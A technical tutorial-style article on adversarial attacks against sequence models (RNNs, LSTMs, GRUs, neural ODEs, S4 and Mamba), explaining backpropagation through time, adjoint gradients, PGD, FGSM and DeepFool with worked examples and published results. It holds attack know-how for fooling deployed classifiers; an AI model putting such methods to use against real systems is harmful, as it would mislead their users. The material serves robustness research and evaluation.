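# PGD and DeepFool attacks on recurrent and continuous-time sequence models

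## Sequence models and adversarial perturbations

A sequence model is a neural network that processes ordered data, such as sound samples, heartbeat recordings or words, and whose output depends on the order as well as the values. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that an attacker chooses to make the network answer wrongly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool are algorithms that search for such changes. Researchers first developed them against image classifiers and have since run them on sequence models, in part to test whether some architectures resist these attacks better than others.

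*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel tailored to the network reduced its accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large left accuracy at 51%, although a person could hardly read the digits. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, so attacks search for a direction that causes errors.

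### A digit as a sequence of 784 pixels

Those digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, turned them into a sequence task known as pixel-by-pixel (or sequential) MNIST. Their networks received each image as a sequence x_1, …, x_784, one pixel per step from the top left corner to the bottom right, and classified the digit after the last pixel.

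A recurrent neural network (RNN) handles such a sequence with a hidden state h_t, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

h_t = φ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the current pixel, and φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. The matrices W and U and the vector b hold the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and are the same at all 784 steps. After the last step, a final layer turns h_784 into ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer.

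The first pixel can influence that answer only through 783 further updates. If each update shrinks the pixel's effect on the hidden state by 1%, about 0.0004 of the effect is left at the end, and if each update enlarges it by 1%, it grows about 2,400-fold. This makes simple RNNs hard to train on long sequences, and most of the designs below are attempts to keep the factor by which each update multiplies the effect close to one.

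The long short-term memory network (LSTM) gives each unit a memory cell controlled by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The cell's new content is the old content times the forget gate, plus a candidate value times the input gate. An output gate sets how much of the cell's content passes into the hidden state. Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, interpret the forget gate as a time constant, with a value of 0.99 meaning that the cell's content fades over roughly 100 steps. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has only two gates. Its update gate mixes the old state with a new candidate, and its reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into that candidate.

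A continuous-time RNN describes the hidden state with a differential equation that the input drives:

dh/dt = f(h, x)

The function f gives the rate at which the state changes. A computer has to solve the equation in steps, and the simplest method is Euler's, which follows the current rate for a short time Δt:

h_t = h_{t−1} + Δt · f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

If f(h, x) = −h + φ(W h + U x + b) and Δt = 1, the old state cancels, leaving exactly the RNN update above. Razzaq and colleagues note that this connection between the two kinds of network went largely unrecognised for decades. Other solvers evaluate f more than once per step for greater accuracy, and some continuous-time models replace the solver with a formula that approximates the solution directly. The continuous form matters for robustness because it lets researchers apply stability theory, the mathematical study of whether a small disturbance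 to a system dies out or grows.

A state space model (SSM) keeps the differential equation but makes it linear:

dh/dt = A h + B x,  y = C h + D x

Discretising the continuous-time model gives the recurrence h_t = Ā h_{t−1} + B̄ x_t, where Ā and B̄ are computed from A, B and the step size Δt. One common method, the zero-order hold, treats the input as constant within each step and gives Ā = exp(A Δt). Practical models stack several such layers with nonlinear functions in between. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) compare the main variants in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, and also feed digits to their models as 784 single pixels. S4 uses the same matrices at every step, whereas in Mamba the input matrix, output matrix and step size depend on the current input.

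Within a single S4 layer, an adversarial perturbation adds the same response to the output for every digit. In a Mamba layer, the perturbation also changes the parameters that process it, so its effect depends on the digit.

### Why researchers compare networks on this task

Pixel-by-pixel MNIST began as a memory test. Le and colleagues found that ordinary RNNs failed altogether and an LSTM got 34% of the test digits wrong, while an RNN whose matrix W was initialized to the identity, so that each state began as a copy of the previous one, got 3% wrong. The LSTM's error rate probably reflects its training more than its architecture, since *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (Erichson, Azencot and colleagues, 2020) lists an LSTM baseline with 97.3% accuracy. The recurrent networks in that table range from 94.1% to 99.4%.

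Scores on unaltered digits are so close that they no longer separate the designs very well, but accuracy under attack can. The task also takes little compute, and image research has already established the range of pixel values and what counts as a small change. A recurrent network that has lost the early pixels by the final step has also lost any perturbation of them, whereas one that preserves those pixels well may preserve the perturbation too. Better memory could therefore reduce robustness, and one would expect to see this tradeoff on long sequences.

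The task may require less memory than the figure of 784 suggests. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies* (2021) notes that a network can solve the ordered version with fairly short-range information. The permuted version, which shuffles the pixels of every image in the same fixed way, requires the network to combine distant inputs. For their attacks, Erichson and colleagues used an easier format, 98 steps of 8 pixels each, so that all the networks would reach about the same training loss. In this format, the first pixels are 97 updates away from the answer instead of 783.

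A digit image scanned pixel by pixel is also an unusual sequence, because its order comes from the scan. Flattening the image can move connected pixels far apart, as *R-Transformer* (2019) observes, and a pixel directly below another arrives 28 steps later. A heartbeat recording (an electrocardiogram, or ECG) follows the order of events in the body. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which restricts the attacker, while ECG readings have no such fixed limits, according to *ECGadv* (2019).

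The larger difference is in what counts as a small perturbation. A slight change in brightness leaves a digit legible, but two heartbeats that look alike to a physician can still be far apart when subtracted value by value, as *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) illustrates. The opposite failure, counting a large change as small, is worse for an evaluation. In the experiments of *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022), some attacked signals ended up further from their originals than signals of two different classes are from each other, so the network's changed answer may be correct. Measures that compare the shapes of curves come closer to human judgement but take longer to compute. In *ECGadv*, one attack iteration took 12.28 seconds with a shape-based measure and 0.05 seconds with an ordinary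 norm.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) applied image attacks to a large archive of natural time series and found the networks vulnerable there too. In one example, a slight change to the spectrograph of a coffee sample changed the network's classification from Robusta to Arabica. Attacks can also target models that don't assign classes. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) runs PGD on a state space model that predicts future values, to make the prediction error as large as possible before a detector raises the alarm. The methods therefore carry over from digits to other signals, but the numbers, especially the perturbation sizes, need to be justified again each time.

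### Perturbations and how to count their successes

The input x is the whole sequence of 784 pixels. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, also a sequence of 784 numbers, and gives the network x + δ. The size of δ is commonly measured by either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any pixel, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use.

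An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular one, such as making the network read a 3 as an 8. PGD and DeepFool are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how strongly each input value pushes the output up or down. Few real attackers know this much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the assumption in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* by citing the principle from cryptography that a system should be secure even if its design is public. They add that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but not vice versa.

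The two algorithms also assume real-valued inputs that can change by any small amount. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that gradient attacks from image research apply to RNNs if the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Words are not continuous. A language network looks up each word in a dictionary and replaces it with a vector, and a slightly shifted vector will usually correspond to no word. Papernot and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to guide swaps of whole words, and measured the perturbation by the number of swaps. Against an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative, about 9 swaps in an average review of 71 words were enough to make it misclassify all 2,000 reviews, which came from its training set and which it had previously classified correctly. The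 method does not ensure that the new sentence is grammatical or keeps its meaning, so a count of swapped words is hard to compare with a norm.

Two percentages summarise an attack on a digit classifier. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. If a network classifies 9,900 of 10,000 digits correctly and an attack causes errors on 990 of those, the success rate is 10% and the robust accuracy is 89.1%.

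Some publications calculate the success rate differently. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) take it over the whole data set, so it equals one minus the robust accuracy, or 10.9% in the example. The choice makes little difference for a network that is nearly perfect on unaltered inputs, but it makes a large difference for the S4 model that Qi and colleagues trained on small colour photographs. That model classified 78.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so under the whole-data-set convention the success rate is 21.2% even without any perturbation.

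### Two questions an attacker can ask

One way to attack is to fix the budget and ask how bad things can get within it. Let L be the loss, a number that rises as the network gives less weight to the true digit y. The attacker then wants to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes this problem central to both attack and defence. Its method, PGD, takes repeated gradient steps to increase the loss and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

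The other way is to leave the budget open and ask for the cheapest error:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the predicted class of x + δ differs from that of x.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point x, also called the margin, as the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. The DeepFool attack estimates this distance by repeatedly replacing the network with a linear approximation, for which the shortest way to another class is easy to compute.

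If the margin of a digit is 1.5, a perturbation of norm 2 can cause an error, but no perturbation of norm 1 can. Exact margins for every test digit would therefore give the robust accuracy at every budget, while a fixed-budget attack gives it for only one value of ε. However, PGD can keep raising the loss after the answer has changed and so produce confident errors, while DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary between two classes, where the network scores them almost equally.

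Neither PGD nor DeepFool gives an exact answer for real networks. The loss has many local maxima, and PGD may stop at one that is not the highest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as a greedy procedure with no guarantee of finding the minimum. If an attack finds a perturbation that causes an error, the margin is at most that perturbation's norm, but a failed search does not establish a lower bound.

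## How an attacker computes gradients through time

PGD and DeepFool start from the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. For a digit presented pixel by pixel, that gradient is a list of 784 numbers, each giving the effect of a slight change to one pixel. In an image classifier whose layers each run once, the chain rule gives these numbers directly. A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself, but the chain rule needs a computation without loops. Researchers training recurrent networks solved this problem in the 1980s, and attackers use the same solution.

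### Unrolling the recurrence

To compute gradients through a recurrent network, an attacker writes out every step of the recurrence as a separate layer. Over 784 pixels, h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b) becomes an ordinary network of 784 layers, which all have the same weights and each receive one new pixel. Training on this unrolled network uses backpropagation through time, which Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) describe in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. The computer runs the sequence forwards and stores every hidden state. It then works backwards to calculate how much a change to each state would alter the loss.

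Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which all the steps share, so the steps' contributions add up to one gradient for W and another for U. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to each x_t, which gives a separate value for every pixel. The backward pass is otherwise the same, so computing one attack gradient takes about as much computation as one training step on that digit.

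To derive the gradient, let D_t be the diagonal matrix that holds the slope of tanh for each unit at step t, which is 1 minus the square of the unit's state. The effects of a small change to the previous state and to the current pixel are then

∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} = D_t W,  ∂h_t/∂x_t = D_t U

Such matrices of partial derivatives are called Jacobians. Pixel x_t can affect the final state h_T only through h_t, then h_{t+1}, and so on, so the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians along the way:

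∂h_T/∂x_t = (D_T W)(D_{T−1} W) ⋯ (D_{t+1} W) · D_t U

For the first of 784 pixels the product contains 783 state-to-state Jacobians, and for the last pixel it contains none. The computer doesn't build this product afresh for each pixel. It carries a row vector g backwards through the sequence:

g_T = ∂L/∂h_T,  ∂L/∂x_t = g_t D_t U,  g_{t−1} = g_t D_t W

One backward pass therefore yields the gradient for all 784 pixels. The gradient in other architectures also involves a product of Jacobians, though the Jacobians differ. In a single S4 layer the product is Ā^{T−t} B̄, and Mamba has an extra term because x_t also changes the matrices.

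### A three-step example

A model with one unit and three inputs is small enough to work out by hand:

h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t,  h_0 = 0

Its class is the sign of h_3. For the input x = (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), the states are h_1 = 0.4, h_2 = 0.4 and h_3 = 0.3, so the model answers "positive". Unrolling gives

h_3 = 0.25 x_1 + 0.5 x_2 + x_3

and the gradient of h_3 with respect to the input is (0.25, 0.5, 1). The state-to-state Jacobian is 0.5, the input Jacobian is 1, and x_1 passes through two updates, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

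Each of the three inputs contributes 0.1 to h_3, but an attacker who can change only one of them must lower x_3 by 0.3, x_2 by 0.6 or x_1 by 1.2 to bring h_3 to zero. Because the model is linear, its gradient does not depend on the input values. In a network with tanh units, the slopes in D_t depend on the states, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes and an attacker has to recompute it after changing the inputs.

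### Influence over fifty steps

Pascanu and colleagues illustrate the training problem with a single unit that runs for 50 steps without inputs. In the linear version, the state is multiplied by w at each step. If the unit also receives inputs, so that h_t = w h_{t−1} + x_t, the weight of x_t in h_50 is w^{50−t}. With w = 0.9, the first input has a weight of 0.9^49 ≈ 0.006, compared with 1 for the last. With w = 1.02, the first input's weight is about 2.6, so an attacker can change h_50 more by perturbing early inputs than by perturbing late ones by the same amount.

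The norm then determines how the attack distributes its changes over time. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attack changes all 50 by the full ε and needs only the signs of the gradient. Although these changes are equal in size, with w = 0.9 the last ten produce about 65% of the total effect. Under an ℓ2 budget, the inputs share a single limit, and the best change is proportional to the gradient. For the same w, about 88% of the squared perturbation then falls on the last ten steps. With w = 1.02, the early inputs have more effect than the late ones, but the imbalance is smaller. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the first ten steps produce about 29% of the effect and the last ten 13%.

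In a real network, W is a matrix, and the product also includes the slopes of tanh, which lie between 0 and 1. If the norm of W is below 1, the influence of early inputs must fade exponentially. It can explode only if the norm is above 1, and even then the flat parts of the tanh curve may shrink the product enough to prevent it. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the gradient by a product of such norms, and the same bound limits how much an attacker can achieve by perturbing an early input.

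A network that classifies pixel-by-pixel MNIST well can't let its hidden state fade strongly in every direction. The last few rows of an MNIST image are usually blank, so the network has to carry the information it needs across roughly a hundred black pixels. Shrinking by a factor of 0.9 per step would reduce that signal to a few hundred-thousandths of its original size. The trained network must therefore keep some combinations of units almost unchanged, along with any perturbations to them.

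### What trained networks do with early inputs

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) measured input gradients in LSTMs to find out which inputs mattered for an answer. An attacker uses the same gradients. They traced the fading of gradients for early inputs mainly to the forget gate. With the gates held fixed, a memory cell behaves like the one-unit model above, with the forget gate in place of w.

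The test sequences had 100 steps of random noise, with a block of informative values added at the beginning, middle or end. With the block in the first 30 steps, the LSTM classified 53.4% of the sequences correctly, barely better than chance. Its tiny early gradients were accurate, because it had not learned to use those steps. With the block in steps 30 to 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% correctly, yet the score for the overlap between its gradients and the informative values was 0.000. The score is strict (the best network in that comparison reached only 0.124), but the result shows that an attacker who relies on gradients can miss important inputs. A gradient measures the local slope, which can be almost flat even for an input that matters a great deal to the answer.

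The pattern depends on training as well as architecture. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated these experiments and found the same preference for late steps in a normally trained LSTM, but the preference disappeared under a different training procedure. Two LSTMs with the same equations can therefore expose different parts of the sequence to an attack.

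Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that an input's influence on a later output fades at least exponentially with the distance between them. The theorem covers a single state space layer whose state matrix is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, which includes Mamba. They also tested whole networks on small colour photographs, flattened into sequences of 1,024 pixels and classified from the output at the end. Random noise on the last 32 pixels reduced Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, whereas noise on the first 32 reduced it only to 65.8%. A transformer, which connects every input directly to the output, lost more accuracy from noise at the start (58.0% to 44.7%) than at the end (58.0% to 53.5%).

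Those 32 pixels are 3% of the photograph, and the noise was not designed to exploit the network's weaknesses. An attacker with gradients and a perturbation budget that favors concentrated changes should do at least as well there. In attacks on Mamba, the position of a change can matter as much as its size.

### Word inputs and the first LSTM attack

Papernot and colleagues appear to have been the first to attack an LSTM through its unrolled graph, in 2016. They computed the Jacobian of the output with respect to every input step, as above. Their film review classifier averaged the LSTM's states over the whole review before classifying it. Each word therefore had a short path to the output through the state at its own step, as well as a longer path through all later states, so changing an early word could alter the output even if the word's effect on the state faded over dozens of updates.

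A shifted word vector usually matches no word, so Papernot and colleagues searched the network's 10,000-word dictionary for a real word in roughly the gradient's direction. Each word is stored as a vector of 128 numbers. For a chosen position in the review, the search compares the signs of the gradient with the signs of the difference between the current word's vector and each candidate's, and replaces the word with the candidate whose signs match most closely.

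This search picks the new word whose direction is the closest match, however far away that word is. A given swap may not help, because the gradient describes only small shifts and a swap can be a long jump. The algorithm reruns the classifier after each swap and continues until the answer changes. In one negative review, a single swap was enough: "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night."

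The attack needed about nine word swaps per training review. The classifier labeled only 78.21% of unseen reviews correctly, so it had overfitted badly. The result shows that gradients through an unrolled LSTM can guide an attack, but it is weak evidence of how many word swaps a better-trained LSTM would withstand.

A second experiment in the same work used continuous inputs and a small RNN that produced a sequence of ten outputs. The Jacobian has an entry for every pair of input and output steps, so the attacker can choose inputs that affect the target outputs and leave the others mostly unchanged. To alter the outputs at steps 5 and 8, Papernot and colleagues made large changes only at input steps 4 and 6. The Jacobian had correctly reflected the delays in the training data, which linked each output to an input one or two steps earlier. They showed this in one example and did not measure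 how often it works.

### Attacking without the rest of the sequence

Backpropagation through time needs the complete sequence before it can start, and an attacker disturbing a live signal, such as a spoken command, doesn't have it. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a second network that chooses perturbations for upcoming data points based on the ones already observed. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) replaced the second network with a formula from control theory.

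They treat the RNN as a system with state h and the perturbation as the control input. The attacker chooses a function V(h) that is low when the state is where the correct class needs it to be and higher elsewhere. At each step the attacker takes the current input and the current, already disturbed state, and adds

d = α · sign(∇_x f · ∇_h V)

where f is the rate of change of the state, ∇_x f is its derivative with respect to the input and α is the size of the change. This is the direction that raises V fastest at that moment. It takes one Jacobian per step, with no backward pass and no knowledge of later inputs. The attacker does need to see each input before the network receives it.

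The rule is greedy, so it can produce a weaker attack than the full gradient would. In the three-step model with h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t, an attacker who lowers the state as much as possible at every step subtracts α from each input, and h_3 falls by 1.75α. The full gradient would produce the same attack. If the factor were −0.5, the gradient would be (0.25, −0.5, 1), so adding α at the second step would lower h_3. The greedy attacker subtracts α there and lowers h_3 by only 0.75α in total.

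Deka and colleagues attacked a GRU that classifies sine waves by their period, and compared the greedy perturbation with an optimal one computed from the whole sequence. In the example they show, the two perturbations changed sign at the same moments and both caused a confident error. The GRU had two hidden units, and we can't judge from one example how much less effective the greedy perturbation is on larger networks.

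#### How far the states can separate

The control view also gives a limit on the damage. Let h_1 be the original path of the state and h_2 the disturbed one. For V(h) = aᵀh + b, Deka and colleagues derive

c · ‖h_2(t) − h_1(t)‖ ≤ γ(t) · exp(∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

Here c is a constant that depends on a, β is the norm of the derivative of f with respect to the state, and γ is α times the accumulated size of the derivative of f with respect to the input. The bound grows only linearly with the input weights, which act through γ, while the state weights act through β, which is in the exponent. A designer who wants a small bound should therefore look at the state-to-state weights first, and several stability-based architectures constrain them.

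The bound is a very loose estimate of the actual damage because its exponent contains a norm, which is never negative, so the exponential can't shrink. For example, the three-step model halves every disturbance at each update. Written as a differential equation, it still has β = 0.5 per step, so the bound is 3α · e^1.5 ≈ 13.4α, while the true change is 1.75α.

Deka and colleagues get around this with matrix measures, which can be negative and so can measure contraction as well as growth. These give a condition under which the two paths keep separating even after the attacker stops. In a tanh network, every state lies between −1 and 1, so no two paths can separate exponentially forever, and the condition can hold only over part of the range of states. The theorem explains how an error can grow once it has started, but it doesn't prove in general that every input to such a network has an adversarial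 perturbation.

#### Results on digits and movement data

The MNIST experiment used a plain RNN with 56 hidden units that received each image as 28 rows of 28 pixels. The table gives its accuracy on 10,000 test images for different limits on how much the attack can change any pixel. The success rates are calculated from those accuracies, assuming the attack never corrects a wrong answer.

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Approximate success rate |
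|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | – |
| 0.05 | 61.34% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 29.76% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 12.83% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 10.29% | 89% |

At a budget of 0.1, an attack that needs no future inputs makes the network get wrong more than two thirds of the digits it had classified correctly. Accuracy levels off near 10%, about what random guessing would score. An attacker with full access would hope for 0%, so the remaining correct answers probably reflect the limits of a one-pass attack more than any robustness in the network. This network also takes only 28 steps, so the path from the first row to the answer is much shorter than in the 784-step format.

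On motion-sensor recordings, the attack's success rate against a GRU depended heavily on the activity. With changes of at most 0.15, the attack succeeded on every "sitting" and "standing" recording in the sample, 84% to 89% of the recordings of the three kinds of walking, and only 21% of the "lying down" recordings. Sitting and standing produce similar signals, and the network confused them fairly often even without an attack.

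Deka and colleagues also attacked an LSTM on film reviews and met the same obstacle as Papernot and colleagues. Deka's group went through each review once, in order, and chose each replacement from 20 candidates that a language model scored as plausible after the preceding four words. The altered reviews they print are still awkward in places.

### Gradients through a differential equation solver

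In a continuous-time RNN, the state between two inputs follows dh/dt = f(h, x), and a solver computes it in small steps. An attacker can also unroll those steps. For Euler's method, the state-to-state Jacobian is I + Δt · ∂f/∂h, where I is the identity matrix, and the rest of the gradient computation is unchanged. Unrolling the solver takes more memory. With six solver steps per pixel, a 784-pixel digit requires 4,704 stored states.

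Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, avoid storing them by using the adjoint method. The adjoint a(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time t, the continuous counterpart of the vector g above. Inserting Euler's Jacobian into the backward rule gives g_{t−1} = g_t + Δt · g_t ∂f/∂h, and as Δt shrinks to zero this becomes a differential equation:

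da/dt = −a · ∂f/∂h

A solver runs this equation backwards from the end of the sequence and recomputes h(t) along the way, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of solver steps. If x_t stays constant over its interval, the gradient with respect to x_t is the integral of a · ∂f/∂x over that interval. *KPFlow* (2025) notes that backpropagation through time and the adjoint method are provably identical. This holds as long as both are applied to the same system, either the continuous equation or its discrete steps.

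In practice, backpropagating through the solver and solving the continuous adjoint equation often give different gradients. *A memory-efficient neural ODE framework based on high-level adjoint differentiation* (2022) compares the two for Euler's method and finds that they evaluate the Jacobian at different ends of each step. Their gradients therefore differ even with the same solver and step size, and agree only as the step size goes to zero. If the dynamics function f is linear, the gradients don't differ, because the Jacobian is the same everywhere.

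Recomputing the state backwards adds another error. If the equation pulls neighbouring states together, running it in reverse pushes them apart. A difference that shrinks by a factor of e^10 (about 22,000) on the way forward grows by the same factor on the way back, and so does any rounding error. *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (2020) demonstrates mismatches between the forward and reconstructed paths with a standard solver at its default settings, and stores the forward path at checkpoints to prevent them. *ANODE* (2019) also reports that backward reconstruction can make gradients noisy or wrong. This is a problem for robustness research because the stable networks whose robustness is in question are the hardest to run in reverse.

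Chen and colleagues had argued the opposite, that differentiating through the solver's steps introduces extra numerical error. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the model. If the model is the exact differential equation, the solver's steps are an approximation and so is their gradient. But *A note on the adjoint method for neural ordinary differential equation network* (2024) points out that the network that runs is the discretised one, and that direct backpropagation gives the correct gradient for it. An attacker wants to change the output of the network that runs, so the discretised model is the relevant one here.

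Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, made the same choice for training. They rate the adjoint method's backward accuracy as low and that of backpropagation through the steps as high, and accept that backpropagation uses more memory. Speed doesn't clearly favor either method. Chen and colleagues originally reported that the adjoint's backward pass needed about half as many evaluations of f as the forward pass, but have since corrected this to about 0.8 times as many because of a logging bug. *Lecture notes on rough paths and applications to machine learning* (2024) describes the adjoint as usually slightly slower and recommends it when memory is limited. It also mentions reversible solvers, which save memory without the adjoint's loss of accuracy because they can recover each earlier state exactly from the next one.

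Wrong gradients weaken an attack without producing an error message, and adaptive solvers, which vary their step size with the input, can make this worse through gradient masking. *GradRepair-ODE* (2026), a method for training networks that use such solvers, checks gradients by computing them in different ways and comparing them with finite differences. An attacker can run the finite-difference check by slightly changing one input and running the network again. In the three-step model, raising x_1 by 0.01 should raise h_3 by 0.0025. If it doesn't, the gradient code is wrong.

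## Projected gradient descent on a sequence

Once an attacker has the gradient, the remaining question is how far to move along it. The simplest choice is to use the whole budget at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so FGSM moves every input value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ bound raises the loss more. If the output is w·x, with n weights of average absolute size m, FGSM shifts it by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays small. On a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from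 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, and they listed LSTMs among the models designed that way to make training easier. Because these networks are not exactly linear, a full step of size ε may go well beyond the region where the gradient at x gives a good approximation of the loss. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

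### The algorithm

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated FGSM with a small step size and called the result the basic iterative method. Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point, and their version became the standard first-order test of robustness ("first-order" means that the attack uses gradients but no higher derivatives). One run on a sequence x with true class y goes as follows:

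1. Choose a starting perturbation δ, either zero or a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network over the whole of x + δ and backpropagate through time to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move δ by a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that doesn't. This is the projection.
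5. Return to step 2, and stop after N steps or at the first error.

The norm determines steps 3 and 4. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the update is a sign step followed by a clip:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

The clip treats each value separately and cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its own norm, so that the step has length α however small the gradient is:

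δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂, and if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, then δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

Here the projection scales down the whole perturbation by a single factor, which preserves its direction. A final clip brings x + δ back into the valid input range, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.

The stopping rule is a common source of bugs. A PGD step doesn't always raise the loss, so the attack can find a perturbation that fools the network and still end on one that doesn't. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last point even when an earlier one had succeeded. A correct implementation returns the best point found during the run.

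### PGD on the three-step model

The model h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t, with input (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), gives h_3 = 0.3 and answers "positive". To attack it, take −h_3 as the loss. The gradient of h_3 is (0.25, 0.5, 1) everywhere, so an ℓ∞ step of α = 0.05 subtracts 0.05 from all three inputs and lowers h_3 by 0.05 × 1.75 = 0.0875. Starting from δ = 0:

| Step | h_3 with ε = 0.1 | h_3 with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
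| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.125 | −0.05 |

With ε = 0.1, the perturbation reaches the limit at the second step. Clipping undoes every later step, and the attack fails with h_3 at 0.125. Because the model is linear, no perturbation within that limit can lower h_3 further. With ε = 0.2, the fourth step changes the sign of h_3 and the attack succeeds.

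If the attacker had stopped after three steps, the second attack would also have failed, even though the budget is large enough to cause an error. N steps of size α can change each value by at most N·α, which here is 0.15. FGSM would have reached −0.05 with its single step of 0.2.

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, three steps of an ℓ2 attack produce δ ≈ (−0.07, −0.13, −0.26) and lower h_3 by 0.344, to −0.044. A perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm but equal changes to all three inputs lowers h_3 by only 0.303. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (2025) proves in general that a single small step along the gradient raises the loss more than a step of equal ℓ2 norm along the gradient's sign.

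### Step size, starting points and restarts

Starting from δ = 0, N steps of size α can reach the edge of the budget only if N·α is at least ε. With a random start, a value may begin at the wrong end of its range and have to travel 2ε. In the three-step model with ε = 0.2, the worst possible start is +0.2 on every input, where PGD needs eight steps of 0.05 instead of four. Carlini and colleagues give a corresponding rule of thumb that the number of iterations should be proportional to the budget divided by the step size.

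Real gradients change sign during an attack, so a sensible attack allows more total movement than this minimum. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, give a step size range of ε/N to ε for time series. At the lower end, a single reversed step keeps a value from reaching the edge of its range. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of 0.25ε on images of clothing, a total of 5ε, and found that the loss levelled off before the last step. If the step size is as large as α = 2ε, every sign step moves each value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack can only jump between extremes.

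Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify the fixed step size as a weakness of PGD. In their tests, the loss usually flattened after a few iterations, often below the value a better search could reach. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. It halves the step size when progress slows and then continues from the best point found so far.

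A random start helps when the gradient at the original input is useless. Carlini and colleagues report that it can reduce the perturbation needed by about 10%, and that at least 10 starting points have worked well in earlier studies. With several restarts, the attack counts as successful on a digit if any run causes an error.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of these settings on an image network that they had trained to resist PGD, with ε = 0.3 and, in their main attack, steps of 0.01:

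| Attack | Steps | Starting points | Gradients per digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
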